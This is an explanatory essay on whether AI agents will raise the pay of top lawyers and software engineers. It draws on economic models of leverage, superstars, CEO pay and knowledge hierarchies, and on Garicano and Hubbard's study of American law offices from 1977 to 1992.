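# Will AI raise the pay of top professionals? Leverage, lawyers and software engineers

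## What is the leverage argument about AI and expert pay?

The leverage argument is that AI agents multiply what one expert can get done, so expert judgement should become more valuable and the most skilled people in a profession should earn more. Others expect the opposite, because they think automation makes professional work cheaper and spreads competence to more people, with the gains going to clients, employers or the companies that sell AI. Law and software engineering make a useful comparison because AI agents already do a good deal of the work in both, and the two professions pay their people in very different ways.

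Leverage, in this debate, means getting more output from one expert's judgement by having other people or machines do the rest of the work. Long before AI, lawyers used the word for the ratio of associates to partners, who profit from the hours their associates bill. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own and returns the result. Early legal agents followed checklists and templates that lawyers had designed. Newer ones decide the steps themselves, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Intelligence, Rearranged* (2026), a trade-press article that draws heavily on the products of one vendor, Harvey. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) likens running many agents in parallel to directing a distributed workforce, which helps explain why a term from managing junior staff is also used for machines.

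Judgement means deciding what is worth doing, and whether a result is good enough, when no written rule gives the answer. Routine work follows known patterns and usually goes to junior staff. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives drafting a standard non-disclosure agreement and writing a script to clean up data as examples of routine work. Its examples of judgement are recognising that a novel business structure needs its own contract language and spotting a subtle security hole in AI-generated code.

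Top professionals here are the people whose judgement others pay to rely on. In law, they are mainly the equity partners of large commercial firms. In software, they are leading AI researchers and the senior engineers who set technical direction for many others. A first-year associate at a large firm may earn more than most workers but is not in this group, because someone else decides whether the associate's work is good enough.

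AI companies pay researchers to build AI, and their high bids reflect what they hope to earn from better models. Those bids are weak evidence of what a lawyer or a bank's programmer can earn by using the models, and even weaker evidence of average pay across an occupation whose work AI could do.

### The argument at its strongest

Garicano (2025), an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest version of the argument in *AI and the Future of Talent*. He calls AI the "ultimate leverage machine" and builds his case on two older theories. One is Sherwin Rosen's 1981 account of superstars, in which a few people capture most of the value in a market when quantity cannot make up for quality (ten mediocre experts do not equal one great one) and technology lets a single performance serve a mass market cheaply. Garicano argues that AI does for judgement what recordings did for singing.

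Garicano also draws on his own theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable workers handle the frequent problems and pass the exceptions up to someone who knows more. Experts then spend their time only on cases that need them. An agent with basic knowledge can take the junior's place in that hierarchy. It competes with juniors and gives the expert a cheap way to apply the same judgement to many more cases. The prediction depends on agents being able to work alone but knowing less than the expert, and in September 2025 Garicano still classed generative AI as largely of that kind.

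In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use a model to show why a tool could favour people with better judgement. A worker improves a piece of work in rounds, and in each round spots another worthwhile improvement with probability γ, which they call opportunity judgement. Each improvement brings a net benefit M, and the process stops the first time the worker sees nothing more to do. The expected value of the whole job is then V = γM / (1 − γ), which is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 9M for one with γ = 0.9. If a tool doubles M for both, the weaker worker gains M and the stronger gains 9M, so the gap between them doubles, although their ratio stays at nine to one.

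By contrast, the same paper treats the tool as a substitute for skill in carrying out the work. It also identifies a separate skill, payoff judgement, which means knowing which action to take in a given situation, such as which treatment suits a diagnosis. The tool usually makes payoff judgement more valuable, but can make it less valuable if people respond by cutting their own effort too far. An expert whose reputation rests on fast, polished execution therefore has less to gain than one who sees what the work still lacks.

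Quality may matter as much as volume. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that a job consists of essential tasks and that a weak result on one lowers the value of the rest. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so partial automation can raise labour income. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and spends that time on strategy.

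Practitioners tend to state the argument as a ratio. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the other 10% "will cause humans to become highly leveraged, increasing compensation", though he did not expect this to last. At a briefing in May 2026, he said that the remaining tenth expands to fill the working day and productivity rises about tenfold (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The programmer Kent Beck had given a more extreme ratio in 2023. In *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0*, he wrote that the other 10% were worth a thousand times what they had been, but admitted that he did not know which skills belonged in which group. Two years later, in an interview that Willison (2025) excerpted, he named some candidates for the valuable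 10%: having a vision, setting milestones towards it and keeping a design's complexity under control.

Beck says he was extrapolating wildly from a couple of experiences, and Amodei's company sells the agents, so the economists' mechanisms deserve more weight than either man's numbers.

### Four links

For an expert's pay to rise in the way the argument predicts, four things must all hold:

1. Agents raise the expert's output.
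2. The extra output still finds buyers at a good price.
3. Agents do not replace the expert's own contribution.
4. The expert keeps the gain, and it does not pass to the client, the employer or the AI vendor.

Most statements of the argument focus on output, where the case is easiest to make. Even there, the size of the gain depends on a factor that Amodei's tenfold figure leaves out.

### From 10 hours to 3

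Suppose a task takes an expert 8 hours of drafting and 2 hours of judgement. If an agent does the drafting and the expert spends 1 hour checking the draft, the task takes 3 hours of the expert's time instead of 10. The expert can then finish about 3.3 times as many tasks in the same working week.

The agent's own speed does not appear in that sum. A draft that arrives in one minute is worth no more than a draft that arrives in an hour, provided the expert has other work to do meanwhile. Checking time makes the difference:

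| Hours spent checking | Expert's hours per task | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 times |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 10 | No change |

The slowest component limits the speed of the whole system, a principle engineers know as Amdahl's law. With 2 hours of judgement left, no agent can raise output more than fivefold, and every hour of checking lowers that figure. If the expert also has to redo one draft in five from scratch, the average task takes 4.6 hours and the gain falls to about 2.2 times. In the 90/10 version, if checking takes as long as the remaining tenth of the job, output rises fivefold instead of tenfold.

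Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this limit. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human hours. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take longer to check, and a firm under competitive pressure may skip the check. Its experts would then appear to reach the fivefold figure while undetected errors accumulated. They consider a second AI a poor substitute for a human checker because both systems may miss the same errors.

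*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which validating AI output adds to managers' workload but can still widen their span of control, the number of workers or agents that one expert can direct and check.

The 3.3 figure also assumes that the expert used to do the drafting. Many engineers do write their own code, but a law partner who hands the 8 hours of drafting to an associate and spends 1 hour checking it already spends only 3 hours in total. The agent frees none of that partner's time, but it removes the cost of the associate's hours and, with it, the reason for billing them.

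### Why pay need not follow output

An expert who finishes 3.3 times as many tasks brings in about the same revenue as before if the price of each task falls to 30% of its old level, and the agent still costs money to run. Prices could fall that far if every rival has the same agents. In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms can copy AI at will, which raises output and lowers its price. Specialists' wages drop from 4.15 to 2.90 on the model's scale, although employment does not fall.

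A wage reflects what one more worker adds to revenue, which can fall even when the average worker produces more. If a firm has ten experts who each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 10 hours on a task, they complete 2,000 tasks a year. If each task takes 3 hours instead, three experts can do all of them. Unless the firm finds new clients, a fourth expert adds nothing to revenue, even though each of the three produces more than three times as much as before.

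An expert's share of the gain also depends on what rival employers would offer. Experts whose judgement is rare and just as useful at other firms can ask for a large part of it, while those whose productivity comes from their employer's own data and systems have less bargaining power, because the gain stays behind when they leave. In textbook theory, pay and productivity rise together, but Letzing notes in *AI could make us more productive* that they have diverged in the United States and Europe since the 1970s, by an amount that varies with the measure. The causes he lists include a shift of income from workers to shareholders and a concentration of pay rises among senior staff, which has favoured the people the leverage argument is about.

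This argument assumes that AI won't take over the expert's 3 hours of work, but Amodei himself doubts that this will hold for long. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes how farm machinery raised farmers' productivity and wages while people still did part of the work, and how farm employment collapsed once machines did nearly everything. He thinks AI will probably be harder on workers than farm machinery was, partly because developers can find each gap in a model's abilities and train the next model to fill it. Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that senior professionals help train their own replacements when they write down what they know for agents to use.

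In the talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano argues that many jobs survive as bundles, in which the thinking is tied to relationships and to liability if something goes wrong. If firms find a cheap way to separate them, more people can do what is left of the job, and the premium for doing it collapses. A lawyer's work stays bundled when the client wants a named lawyer to answer for the advice, rather than just a document.

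Who keeps the gain then depends on what is scarce, according to a short model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025). When there is too little computing power to handle all the valuable problems, experts who know more than the AI earn the value their extra knowledge adds. When computing power is plentiful and AI agents can work alone, those experts still handle the exceptions, but most of the income goes to whoever controls the supply of problems. If every task still needs a person, all the income goes to labour and pay differences narrow, because deep knowledge adds less when a capable AI is nearly free. A partner with loyal clients comes close to controlling a supply of problems, unlike a salaried specialist with the same knowledge.

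AI vendors also have a claim to some of the value, though perhaps a weak one. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that business customers can switch model providers by changing a configuration setting. In the spring of 2026 they put the price of a widely used Chinese model at $1.15 per million output tokens (fragments of text), compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They expect the value to go to chip makers, users, and firms that reorganise their work around AI. Sharp and colleagues are less sure that users will be able to switch providers freely, because cloud providers and software platforms control the databases and connections that AI agents need for most tasks.

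### How lawyers and engineers earn their pay

Equity partners own part of their firm and share its profits, which are what remains after the firm has paid for salaries, rent and software. Firms divide these profits by seniority, by the business each partner brings in, or by both. Associates are salaried lawyers, usually junior. At large American firms, their salaries generally rise on a fixed scale with each year of experience, and a bonus may depend on hours worked. The firm bills clients an hourly rate for associates' recorded time. Part of that money covers the associates' salaries and training, and the rest goes towards overheads and the partners' profit.

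If a firm bills by the hour, reducing a task from 10 hours to 3 cuts the bill by 70% unless the firm raises its rate. If it charges a fixed fee, it keeps the saving, at least until clients bargain the fee down. Either result directly affects partners' profits. Associates' salaries need not change in the short run, but the firm may change how many associates it wants.

Software engineers at large technology companies receive a base salary, usually a yearly bonus, and equity, which is shares in the employer that they come to own over several years. Their employers rarely bill anyone for their hours. The companies sell software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and tripling the amount of code may add a lot of revenue or none. An engineer who triples their output earns more only through a promotion, a bigger bonus or share grant, or an offer from a rival. Equity passes on some of the company's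 success, but a colleague with the same grant and half the output benefits equally. In the one-person company that Garicano imagines, where a single expert directs many AIs, the engineer would be in the position of today's equity partner, with a claim on all the profit and no salary if there is none.

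## How much did leverage raise top pay before AI?

Economists linked top pay to leverage long before AI agents existed, and they measured the effect in American law firms. Between 1977 and 1992, legal databases, word processors and email made it easier for partners to delegate work to associates. Over the same period, the best-paid lawyers pulled well ahead of the rest. Leverage explains most of the widening gap among the very top earners, but much less of the gap between them and the typical lawyer.

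### Why a slightly better singer earns far more

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen tried to explain why a few people earn enormous sums in fields where their rivals are almost as good. Revenue is price multiplied by the number of buyers, and talent can raise both. A singer who is 10% better than a rival might charge 10% more and sell 50% more recordings, earning 65% more revenue. Economists use the term "superstar effect" for small differences in talent producing large differences in pay because the best can serve a large market.

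The effect depends on less talented people being poor substitutes for the best, and on one more buyer costing little to serve. Recordings keep that cost low, but professionals have to tailor most of their advice to each client. In *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2008), Garicano and Thomas Hubbard, an economist at Northwestern University, give the example of a radiologist, whose knowledge helps a patient only after someone has spent time looking at that patient's x-ray. A lawyer likewise has to read each client's contract.

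Garicano's comparison of AI with recordings is therefore partly about the cost of serving one more client. Before AI, experts lowered that cost by delegating routine cases. Radiologists, for example, give them to trainees.

Delegation also changes who works where. Rosen expected the best lawyers to work in the largest cities, where the market for their talent is biggest. Garicano and Hubbard found a more complicated pattern in 1992 census data. In counties of a given size, lawyers' earnings tended to bunch around two levels, and both levels were higher in larger counties. They attribute this to big cities attracting both the top partners and able lawyers who do better working for those partners than running a small-town practice. The bunching may look sharper than it was, because the data give only the average pay of partners and of associates in each office.

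### Multiplying other people's work

In Robert Lucas's 1978 model, a manager's skill raises the output of everyone they manage. A manager who makes people 10% more productive adds the equivalent of half a worker to a team of 5, and 10 workers to a team of 100. Better managers should therefore get larger teams, and their pay then reflects both their greater skill and the larger team. Economists call this a scale-of-operations effect.

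*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) includes a simple version of Lucas's model that shows how quickly pay can grow with skill. Suppose a manager with skill T uses an amount K of resources to produce T × K^b. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that returns fall more slowly as the operation grows. The manager pays a fixed price for each unit of K and keeps what is left. If the manager chooses the most profitable K, income is proportional to T^(1/(1 − b)). Someone with 10% more skill therefore earns 21% more if b = 0.5 and 46% more if b = 0.75.

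*Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) explains how levels of management affect pay in large organisations. Talent at the top affects the productivity of the managers below, who in turn affect the people below them, so its effects multiply. The most able managers end up running organisations that are disproportionately large relative to their advantage in ability, and their pay rises accordingly.

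### A small edge at a large company

Studies going back to the 1950s have found that, in any one year, a chief executive's pay is roughly proportional to the cube root of company size, so a company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive about twice as much. In the simple version of Lucas's model, pay is proportional to company size itself, so the larger company would pay eight times as much.

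Gabaix and Landier explain this with a model in which companies compete for a limited supply of talented managers. A manager who can add 1% to a company's value is worth $10 million to a company valued at $1 billion, and $1 billion to a company valued at $100 billion. The largest company can outbid the others for the best manager, the second largest hires the next best, and so on. Their formula for pay is:

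w = D × S*^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

Here w is the chief executive's pay, S is the value of that person's own company, and S* is the value of a reference company, such as the 250th largest in the country. D is a constant that depends on how much talent affects earnings and how scarce it is. The other symbols describe how unequal companies are in size (α), how talent is spread among the top managers (β) and how far a manager's impact grows with the size of the company (γ). Their estimates put α and γ at about 1 and β at about two thirds, which gives:

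w = D × S*^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

A chief executive's pay rises with the cube root of the company's size and with the two-thirds power of the size of other large companies. If one company grows eightfold and the rest stay the same size, its chief executive's pay doubles. If all of them grow eightfold, pay also rises eightfold, because every rival can afford to bid more for the same people.

At the 1,000 largest American companies between 1992 and 2004, chief executives' pay rose by about 0.37% for each 1% increase in their own company's value and by about 0.72% for each 1% increase in the reference company's value. Both figures are close to what the formula predicts. From 1980 to 2003, the pay of American chief executives and the value of large companies each rose about sixfold.

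The formula also implies that tiny differences in talent can support very large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier calculate that replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. They inferred the 0.016% from pay and company size by assuming that pay reflects talent, which critics of executive pay dispute. Other economists attribute much of the rise in executive pay to the spread of share options or to boards too weak to stop executives from overpaying themselves. In Gabaix and Landier's model, too, a few companies that overpay can push up pay at all the others.

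*CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, later tested the formula on years outside the original data. Company values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and chief executives' pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the predicted direction both times, but it fell by more than the formula predicts during the crisis.

The comparison with chief executives suggests that the pay of an expert who uses AI agents depends more on the value at stake in the expert's decisions than on the number of agents. The comparison is limited, though, because a large company needs one chief executive however big it becomes, while a law firm without new clients may need fewer partners once each can supervise more work.

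### American law offices, 1977 to 1992

Law offices are unusually well suited to measuring leverage because nearly all of them divide their lawyers into partners and associates. In *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) used confidential US Census Bureau records on thousands of law offices for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992. The records give each office's revenue, its numbers of partners, associates and other staff, what it paid the associates and other staff, and its lawyers' fields of law. The study stops at 1992 because later censuses did not ask about fields.

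The Census did not ask what partners earned either. For 1977 and 1982, the economists subtracted each office's expenses from its revenue and divided the remainder by the number of partners. For 1987 and 1992, they also had to estimate overheads, using law firms that were organised as professional corporations and so reported all their lawyers' pay.

A lawyer in private practice at the 95th percentile of earnings made about $282,000 in 1977 and $373,000 in 1992, both in 1992 dollars. The median lawyer's earnings fell from $81,000 to $77,000, so the ratio between the two rose from 3.5 to 4.8. The ratio of 75th-percentile earnings to the median barely rose.

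Offices also came to use more associates, whose share of all lawyers rose from 29% to 40%. The share of lawyers who were partners in offices without associates fell from about 30% to 20%. At the 95th percentile of leverage, the number of associates per partner rose from 1.17 to 1.67. These teams are small compared with the teams of AI agents people now imagine, and the estimates that follow come from offices of this kind.

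A glut of cheap young lawyers is unlikely to have caused these changes, because the share of lawyers in full-time private practice who were 35 or under fell from 45% in 1980 to 35% in 1990. A general rise in demand for lawyers is also an unlikely explanation, because inequality grew both in the recession of the early 1980s and in the boom that followed.

### What one associate added

To measure leverage, Garicano and Hubbard use what they call a hierarchical production function:

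y = z × (n + 1)^θ

In this formula, y is the output of a partner and their associates, z is the value of what the partner would produce alone, and n is the number of associates per partner. The exponent θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much output grows as the team adds people. If θ were 1, a partner with one associate would produce twice as much as the partner alone. A lower value means that the team loses time to explaining, coordinating and checking.

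They could not observe θ, so they inferred it from hiring. In 1992, offices with associates brought in an average of $204,000 per lawyer, after overheads that rise with revenue. Another associate would have cost about $139,000, including support staff and office space. If each new associate had brought in the average amount, partners should have kept hiring. They stopped, which suggests that the next associate would have brought in only about $139,000. The ratio of this figure to the average is 0.68, compared with 0.58 in 1977.

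More detailed estimates, which allow for each office's size and fields of law, put the average θ at 0.57 in 1977 and 0.71 in 1992. At those values, a partner who hired a first associate gained the equivalent of 0.48 of an extra lawyer in 1977 and 0.63 in 1992. Hence the finding that a first associate leveraged a partner's skill by about 30% more in 1992 than in 1977. That increase applies only to what the associate added, and the two-person team's total output was about 10% higher for a partner of the same skill.

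The inference assumes that partners chose the most profitable number of associates. A firm with enough market power to keep its prices up by limiting its work would also stop hiring early, but Garicano and Hubbard think this is unlikely in an industry with so many competing firms.

Revenue per lawyer rose by about a quarter after inflation, and all of the gain came from applying more valuable skill to the work. Lawyers spent the same share of their time directly on production in 1992 as in 1977. Coordination had become easier, but partners used the improvement to take on more associates, and the larger teams needed more coordination.

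### How much of the pay gap came from leverage

With an estimate of θ, Garicano and Hubbard could calculate what each partner would have earned without associates. They then compared the growth of inequality in those hypothetical earnings with its growth in actual earnings and attributed the difference to leverage:

| Earnings compared | Ratio in 1977 | Ratio in 1992 | Share of the increase due to leverage |
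|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile and 90th percentile | 1.3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| 95th percentile and median | 3.5 | 4.8 | 38% |
| 90th percentile and median | 2.7 | 3.3 | 17% |

Leverage therefore mattered most for the gap between the very top lawyers and those just below them. The gap between top lawyers and the median lawyer widened mostly because the top lawyers' own time became relatively more valuable. Clients may have become willing to pay more for the best advice, for example, or the best lawyers may have become better.

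Leverage's contribution also varied with the kind of work. In offices that advised businesses on matters other than litigation, leverage accounted for 80% of the growth in the pay gap between the 95th and 90th percentiles, but none of the growth in the gap between the 90th percentile and the median. In offices that served individuals outside litigation, inequality grew a great deal, but leverage explained almost none of the increase.

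Garicano and Hubbard regard their figures as a lower bound on how much leverage raised top pay. If leverage makes skill more profitable, lawyers have a reason to invest more in their skills, and the calculation counts the resulting pay as a return on skill alone. It also assumes that clients would have gone to the same offices if partners had worked without associates. Confidentiality rules prevented them from reporting anything above the 95th percentile, so the results leave out the highest-paid lawyers, many of them litigators who take a share of what their clients win.

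### Databases, word processors and email

Partners could delegate more easily in 1992 than in 1977, and Garicano and Hubbard think office technology was part of the reason. Before Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal research databases, associates relied on paper records and colleagues' memories to find relevant cases. A database search gave them some of the guidance they would otherwise have needed from a partner. Word processors let several lawyers edit one document. They also made checking faster, because a lawyer could concentrate on the passages that had changed. Email within offices arrived too late to explain the improvement before the late 1980s.

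The gradual spread of Lexis allowed a rough test. Lexis held state court decisions for 11 states by late 1976 and for all 50 by 1982. Among offices with at least ten partners, those in the 11 early states had an extra advantage in coordination in 1982. They did not have it in 1977, and it was gone by 1987, after the other states had caught up. The economists found no such pattern across offices of all sizes. The early states also contain many of the country's largest legal markets, so something else may have helped their big firms in those years. The pattern survived when the economists allowed separately for six large cities, but they call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

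### "Substantial but not dramatic"

In a 2008 paper, Garicano and Hubbard estimated how much difference associates made in 1992. Lawyers brought in an average of $227,000 each that year. If partners and associates in the same office had each taken a typical share of the work and never collaborated, the average would have been at most about $175,000. Working in a hierarchy therefore raised output by at least 30%, an estimate Garicano and Hubbard kept in their 2016 revision.

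Hierarchy also widened the gap between top and median earnings. In 1992, earnings at the 95th percentile were 4.8 times the median, compared with an estimated 3.7 times if no partner had worked through associates. Hierarchy raised earnings at the 95th percentile by 31% and left the median unchanged. The actual ratio in 1977 was 3.5.

Garicano and Hubbard call the overall effect "substantial but not dramatic". They note that top managers in some other industries earn hundreds of times as much as their subordinates. They suggest that lawyers gain less from leverage because clients' problems are diverse and the solutions tend to be customised. Someone has to spend time on each problem, and explaining a new or unsolved one to a colleague takes more time. By their estimate, these demands on lawyers' time used up about half of what lawyers could have gained from dividing work by difficulty.

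The losses varied by field. Estimated θ was about 0.87 for an office made up entirely of corporate law specialists and about 0.50 for one that represented injured people in negligence claims. In offices that served individuals outside litigation, hierarchy raised the ratio of 95th percentile to median earnings only from 5.1 to 5.6. A technology that makes delegation easier could therefore be worth a good deal to a corporate partner but very little to a lawyer who writes wills.

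### Which of these limits AI changes

AI agents most clearly reduce the cost of having someone spend time on each problem. In 1992, an associate's pay was only 45% of the cost of adding an associate. Most of the rest went on support staff, benefits and overheads. An agent needs no secretary or office. If help becomes cheaper, it is worth using more of it, even when each addition contributes less than the one before.

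The partner's time is harder to save. If agents needed as much explaining and checking as associates did in 1992, when θ was 0.71, an expert with nine agents would produce about as much as five experts working alone, and an expert with 99 agents about as much as 26. These calculations apply the formula to teams far larger than those Garicano and Hubbard studied, but they show how quickly supervision could reduce the gain.

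Agents could raise θ if they need less explanation than a junior lawyer because they can read a client's whole file. They could also lower it, because a partner who has worked with an associate for years knows which parts of that person's drafts to check closely, but may not know this about an agent. Word processors save partners time by letting them check only the passages that changed, but partners would lose that saving if an agent rewrote the whole contract after every comment.

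Legal problems remain diverse. An AI agent can tailor a standard document to a client's circumstances at little cost, but it helps less when the problem is unfamiliar and the partner has to learn the facts before judging whether the answer is right.

AI agents may reduce the time it takes to win clients even less. Garicano and Hubbard acknowledge that part of what they measure as the cost of coordination may come from time spent winning clients. A partner with more associates needs more work to keep them busy, and finding it takes time away from solving legal problems. If agents made drafting and research faster, that partner would need even more clients.

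The technologies of the 1970s and 1980s also raised partners' pay while associates became a larger share of the profession. AI agents can take over much of the associates' work, so partners' pay could rise again without the same growth in junior jobs.

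## When do AI agents serve an expert, and when do they compete with one?

An AI agent that knows far less than a law partner can take over an associate's work, while one that knows nearly as much can take over some of the partner's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies to work out how everyone's pay would change. In the model, agents that can work alone raise the pay of the most knowledgeable people, but an expert who knows only slightly more than the agents may gain little or even earn less.

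### Problems, workers and solvers

Each person in the model has one unit of time and a fixed level of knowledge between 0 and 1. Problems vary in difficulty over the same range, and nobody can tell how hard a problem is without trying it. Someone with knowledge of 0.6 solves 60% of the problems they meet. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

Workers attempt the problems. When a worker fails, a solver looks at the problem, which takes a fraction h of the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer. Solvers do no routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him either and that he worked on exceptions.

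People choose whichever role pays them more, so the least knowledgeable become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers. The best solvers team up with the best workers, who need help less often, so each solver has time for a larger team.

If each worker has knowledge z, each fails on a share 1 − z of problems. A solver with n workers therefore spends h × n × (1 − z) of their time on exceptions. Setting this equal to 1, the whole of the solver's time, gives the span of control:

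n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

With h = 0.2, a solver can support 10 workers who each solve half of their problems, or 25 workers who each solve 80%.

In the model, AI is computing power that any firm can rent. Each unit becomes one agent, and all agents have the same fixed knowledge. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, as a worker or a solver. A non-autonomous AI can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can supervise.

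### What an expert earns from a team of agents

There are too few supervisors for all the autonomous agents, so some agents have to work alone. An agent with knowledge z that works alone solves a share z of its problems and earns its owner z. The owner will not rent it to an expert for less, and competition stops the owner from charging more, so the equilibrium price of the agent is z.

An expert with knowledge s raises each agent's expected output from z to s and pays z to rent it. The expert keeps the difference on every agent:

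pay = n(s − z)

Suppose an expert can solve 90% of problems and h = 0.2. If agents can solve half of all problems, the expert supervises 10 of them, keeps 0.4 on each and earns 4. If agents can solve 80%, the expert supervises 25 but keeps only 0.1 on each, so the expert's pay falls by more than a third, to 2.5.

The expert's pay falls because better agents pass harder problems to the expert. With h = 0.2, the expert has time for five of these exceptions. If agents solve the easiest half of all problems, the expert can solve 80% of the rest, so five exceptions produce four solutions. If agents solve the easiest 80%, the expert can solve only half of the rest, and five exceptions produce 2.5 solutions.

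An expert with s = 1 can solve any problem the agents pass up to them, and so earns 5 in both cases. Everyone else who supervises agents earns less when the agents improve, because they lose more from their smaller lead over the agents than they gain from supervising a larger team. An expert's pay therefore depends on their lead over the agents as well as on the number of agents they supervise.

If agents presented their unsolved problems clearly enough to halve h, the time an expert needs for each exception, each expert could handle twice as many and earn twice as much.

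### Who gains and who loses

The table shows earnings calculated from the model's equations, with h = 0.2 and knowledge spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1. The agents in the three middle columns are autonomous.

| Share of problems the person can solve | No AI | Agents that solve 50% | Agents that solve 80% | Agents that solve 95% | Advice-only AI that solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
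| None | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.86 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.67 |

Without AI, only people who can solve more than about 90% of problems become solvers in this example. Agents that solve 50% or 80% have a worker's knowledge, and Ide and Talamàs call them "basic" AI. Basic AI competes with people who do routine work and lowers their pay. It also increases the demand for solvers, so the most knowledgeable workers move into that role. In IESE Business School's law firm example, an AI that can do an average associate's tasks lowers associates' wages and raises the demand for partners, and the most knowledgeable associates become partners.

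The people who remain workers also lose the best supervisors, who now supervise agents. They take their questions to newly promoted solvers who know less, so they solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs cite what they call anecdotal evidence of this from investment banking, where junior analysts have grown more distant from senior partners as AI has taken over some of their tasks. When agents solve 50% of problems, about 58% of people in the example earn less than before, although total labour income rises.

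The most knowledgeable experts gain even if their teams shrink. Without AI, the top expert in the example supports about 50 workers who each solve 90% of their problems, and keeps less than 0.04 per worker. With agents that each solve half of their problems, the same expert supervises 10 agents but keeps 0.5 per agent. Real teams of lawyers are usually much smaller, so the figures in the table show only the direction of the effects.

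Agents that solve 95% of problems have a solver's knowledge, so the AI is "advanced". The least knowledgeable people now gain because they can get expert help cheaply. Some former solvers return to routine work, and a person who can solve 90% of problems earns slightly less than without AI. People with exactly the same knowledge as the agents always lose, whatever the agents' level, because a firm can replace them for the price of an agent.

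Two conditions protect the top expert's gain. First, handling exceptions must be quick enough that everyone prefers working in a team, which in this example means h is below 0.75. Above that level, AI can sometimes harm even the most knowledgeable people, as Ide and Talamàs found in an earlier version of the paper. Second, the agents must leave some problems unsolved. If they could solve everything, the top expert would earn no more than the price of an agent, which would be 1.

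An AI that can only give advice favours the least knowledgeable people instead. Because it cannot attempt problems itself, some computing power stands idle and the price of computing power falls to zero. The least knowledgeable therefore get free help, and they face no competition from agents. The most knowledgeable always earn less than they would with autonomous agents of the same ability. In the example, they also earn less than they would without any AI, because some workers who used to need their help now ask the AI.

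Output is higher with autonomous agents because they can attempt problems even when no person has time to supervise them, so no computing power stands idle. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would therefore lower both inequality and output. Real products fall between autonomous agents and AI that only advises. Ide and Talamàs point out that Harvey's legal software can review documents and analyse contracts but cannot argue a case in court. Most early workplace experiments tested AI that gave advice, and their results may not apply to agents.

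### An AI that is better at some things and worse at others

An agent may know more case law than any partner and still misread what a client wants. A single scale of knowledge can't capture this, because it implies that an expert can solve everything an agent can, and more. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs 2024, revised July 2026) instead assumes that each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, with the AI stronger in one and the human in the other. The AI tries each problem first, and each one it passes to the human takes the human as long as a new problem would.

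If computing power is plentiful, the human's pay equals the probability of solving a problem that the AI has failed to solve. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, both can solve 10, only the AI can solve 30, only the human can solve 20, and neither can solve the other 40. The AI passes 60 problems up to the human, who solves 20 of them, or 33%. Without the AI, the human would solve 30% of all the problems.

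Now suppose the AI improves in its weaker area and learns to solve 8 of the problems that only the human could solve and 20 of those that neither could. It then passes up 32 problems, of which the human solves 12, or 37.5%. Pay rises even though the AI needs help with fewer problems, because the human spends less time on problems they can't solve. If the AI had instead learned to solve 11 of the human's problems and the same 20 that neither could, the human's success rate would have fallen to 31%, and pay would have fallen too.

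The result changes if people can build on an agent's partial work. Two specialists who can combine their knowledge can solve some problems that neither could solve alone. This raises the human's pay for any given AI, but it also gives the human more to lose as the AI improves. If human and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, the human was already helping to solve every problem the AI newly learns to solve in its weaker area, so improvement there always lowers the human's pay.

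The example also shows that a common measure of human value can mislead. The measure compares a human and an AI working together with the AI working alone. In the case where pay rises, the AI's own success rate goes from 40% to 68% and the joint rate from 60% to 80%. Each hour of the human's time produces more, but the gap between the two rates narrows from 20 points to 12, so the comparison makes people look less useful.

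### Judgement as the expert's lead

In law and software, much of an expert's advantage over an agent may be judgement. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgement as working out how much each possible outcome of a decision would matter, and treats AI as a technology for prediction, which means estimating how likely each outcome is. A litigator might predict a 60% chance of winning a case, but the decision to settle also depends on how much a public loss would hurt the client.

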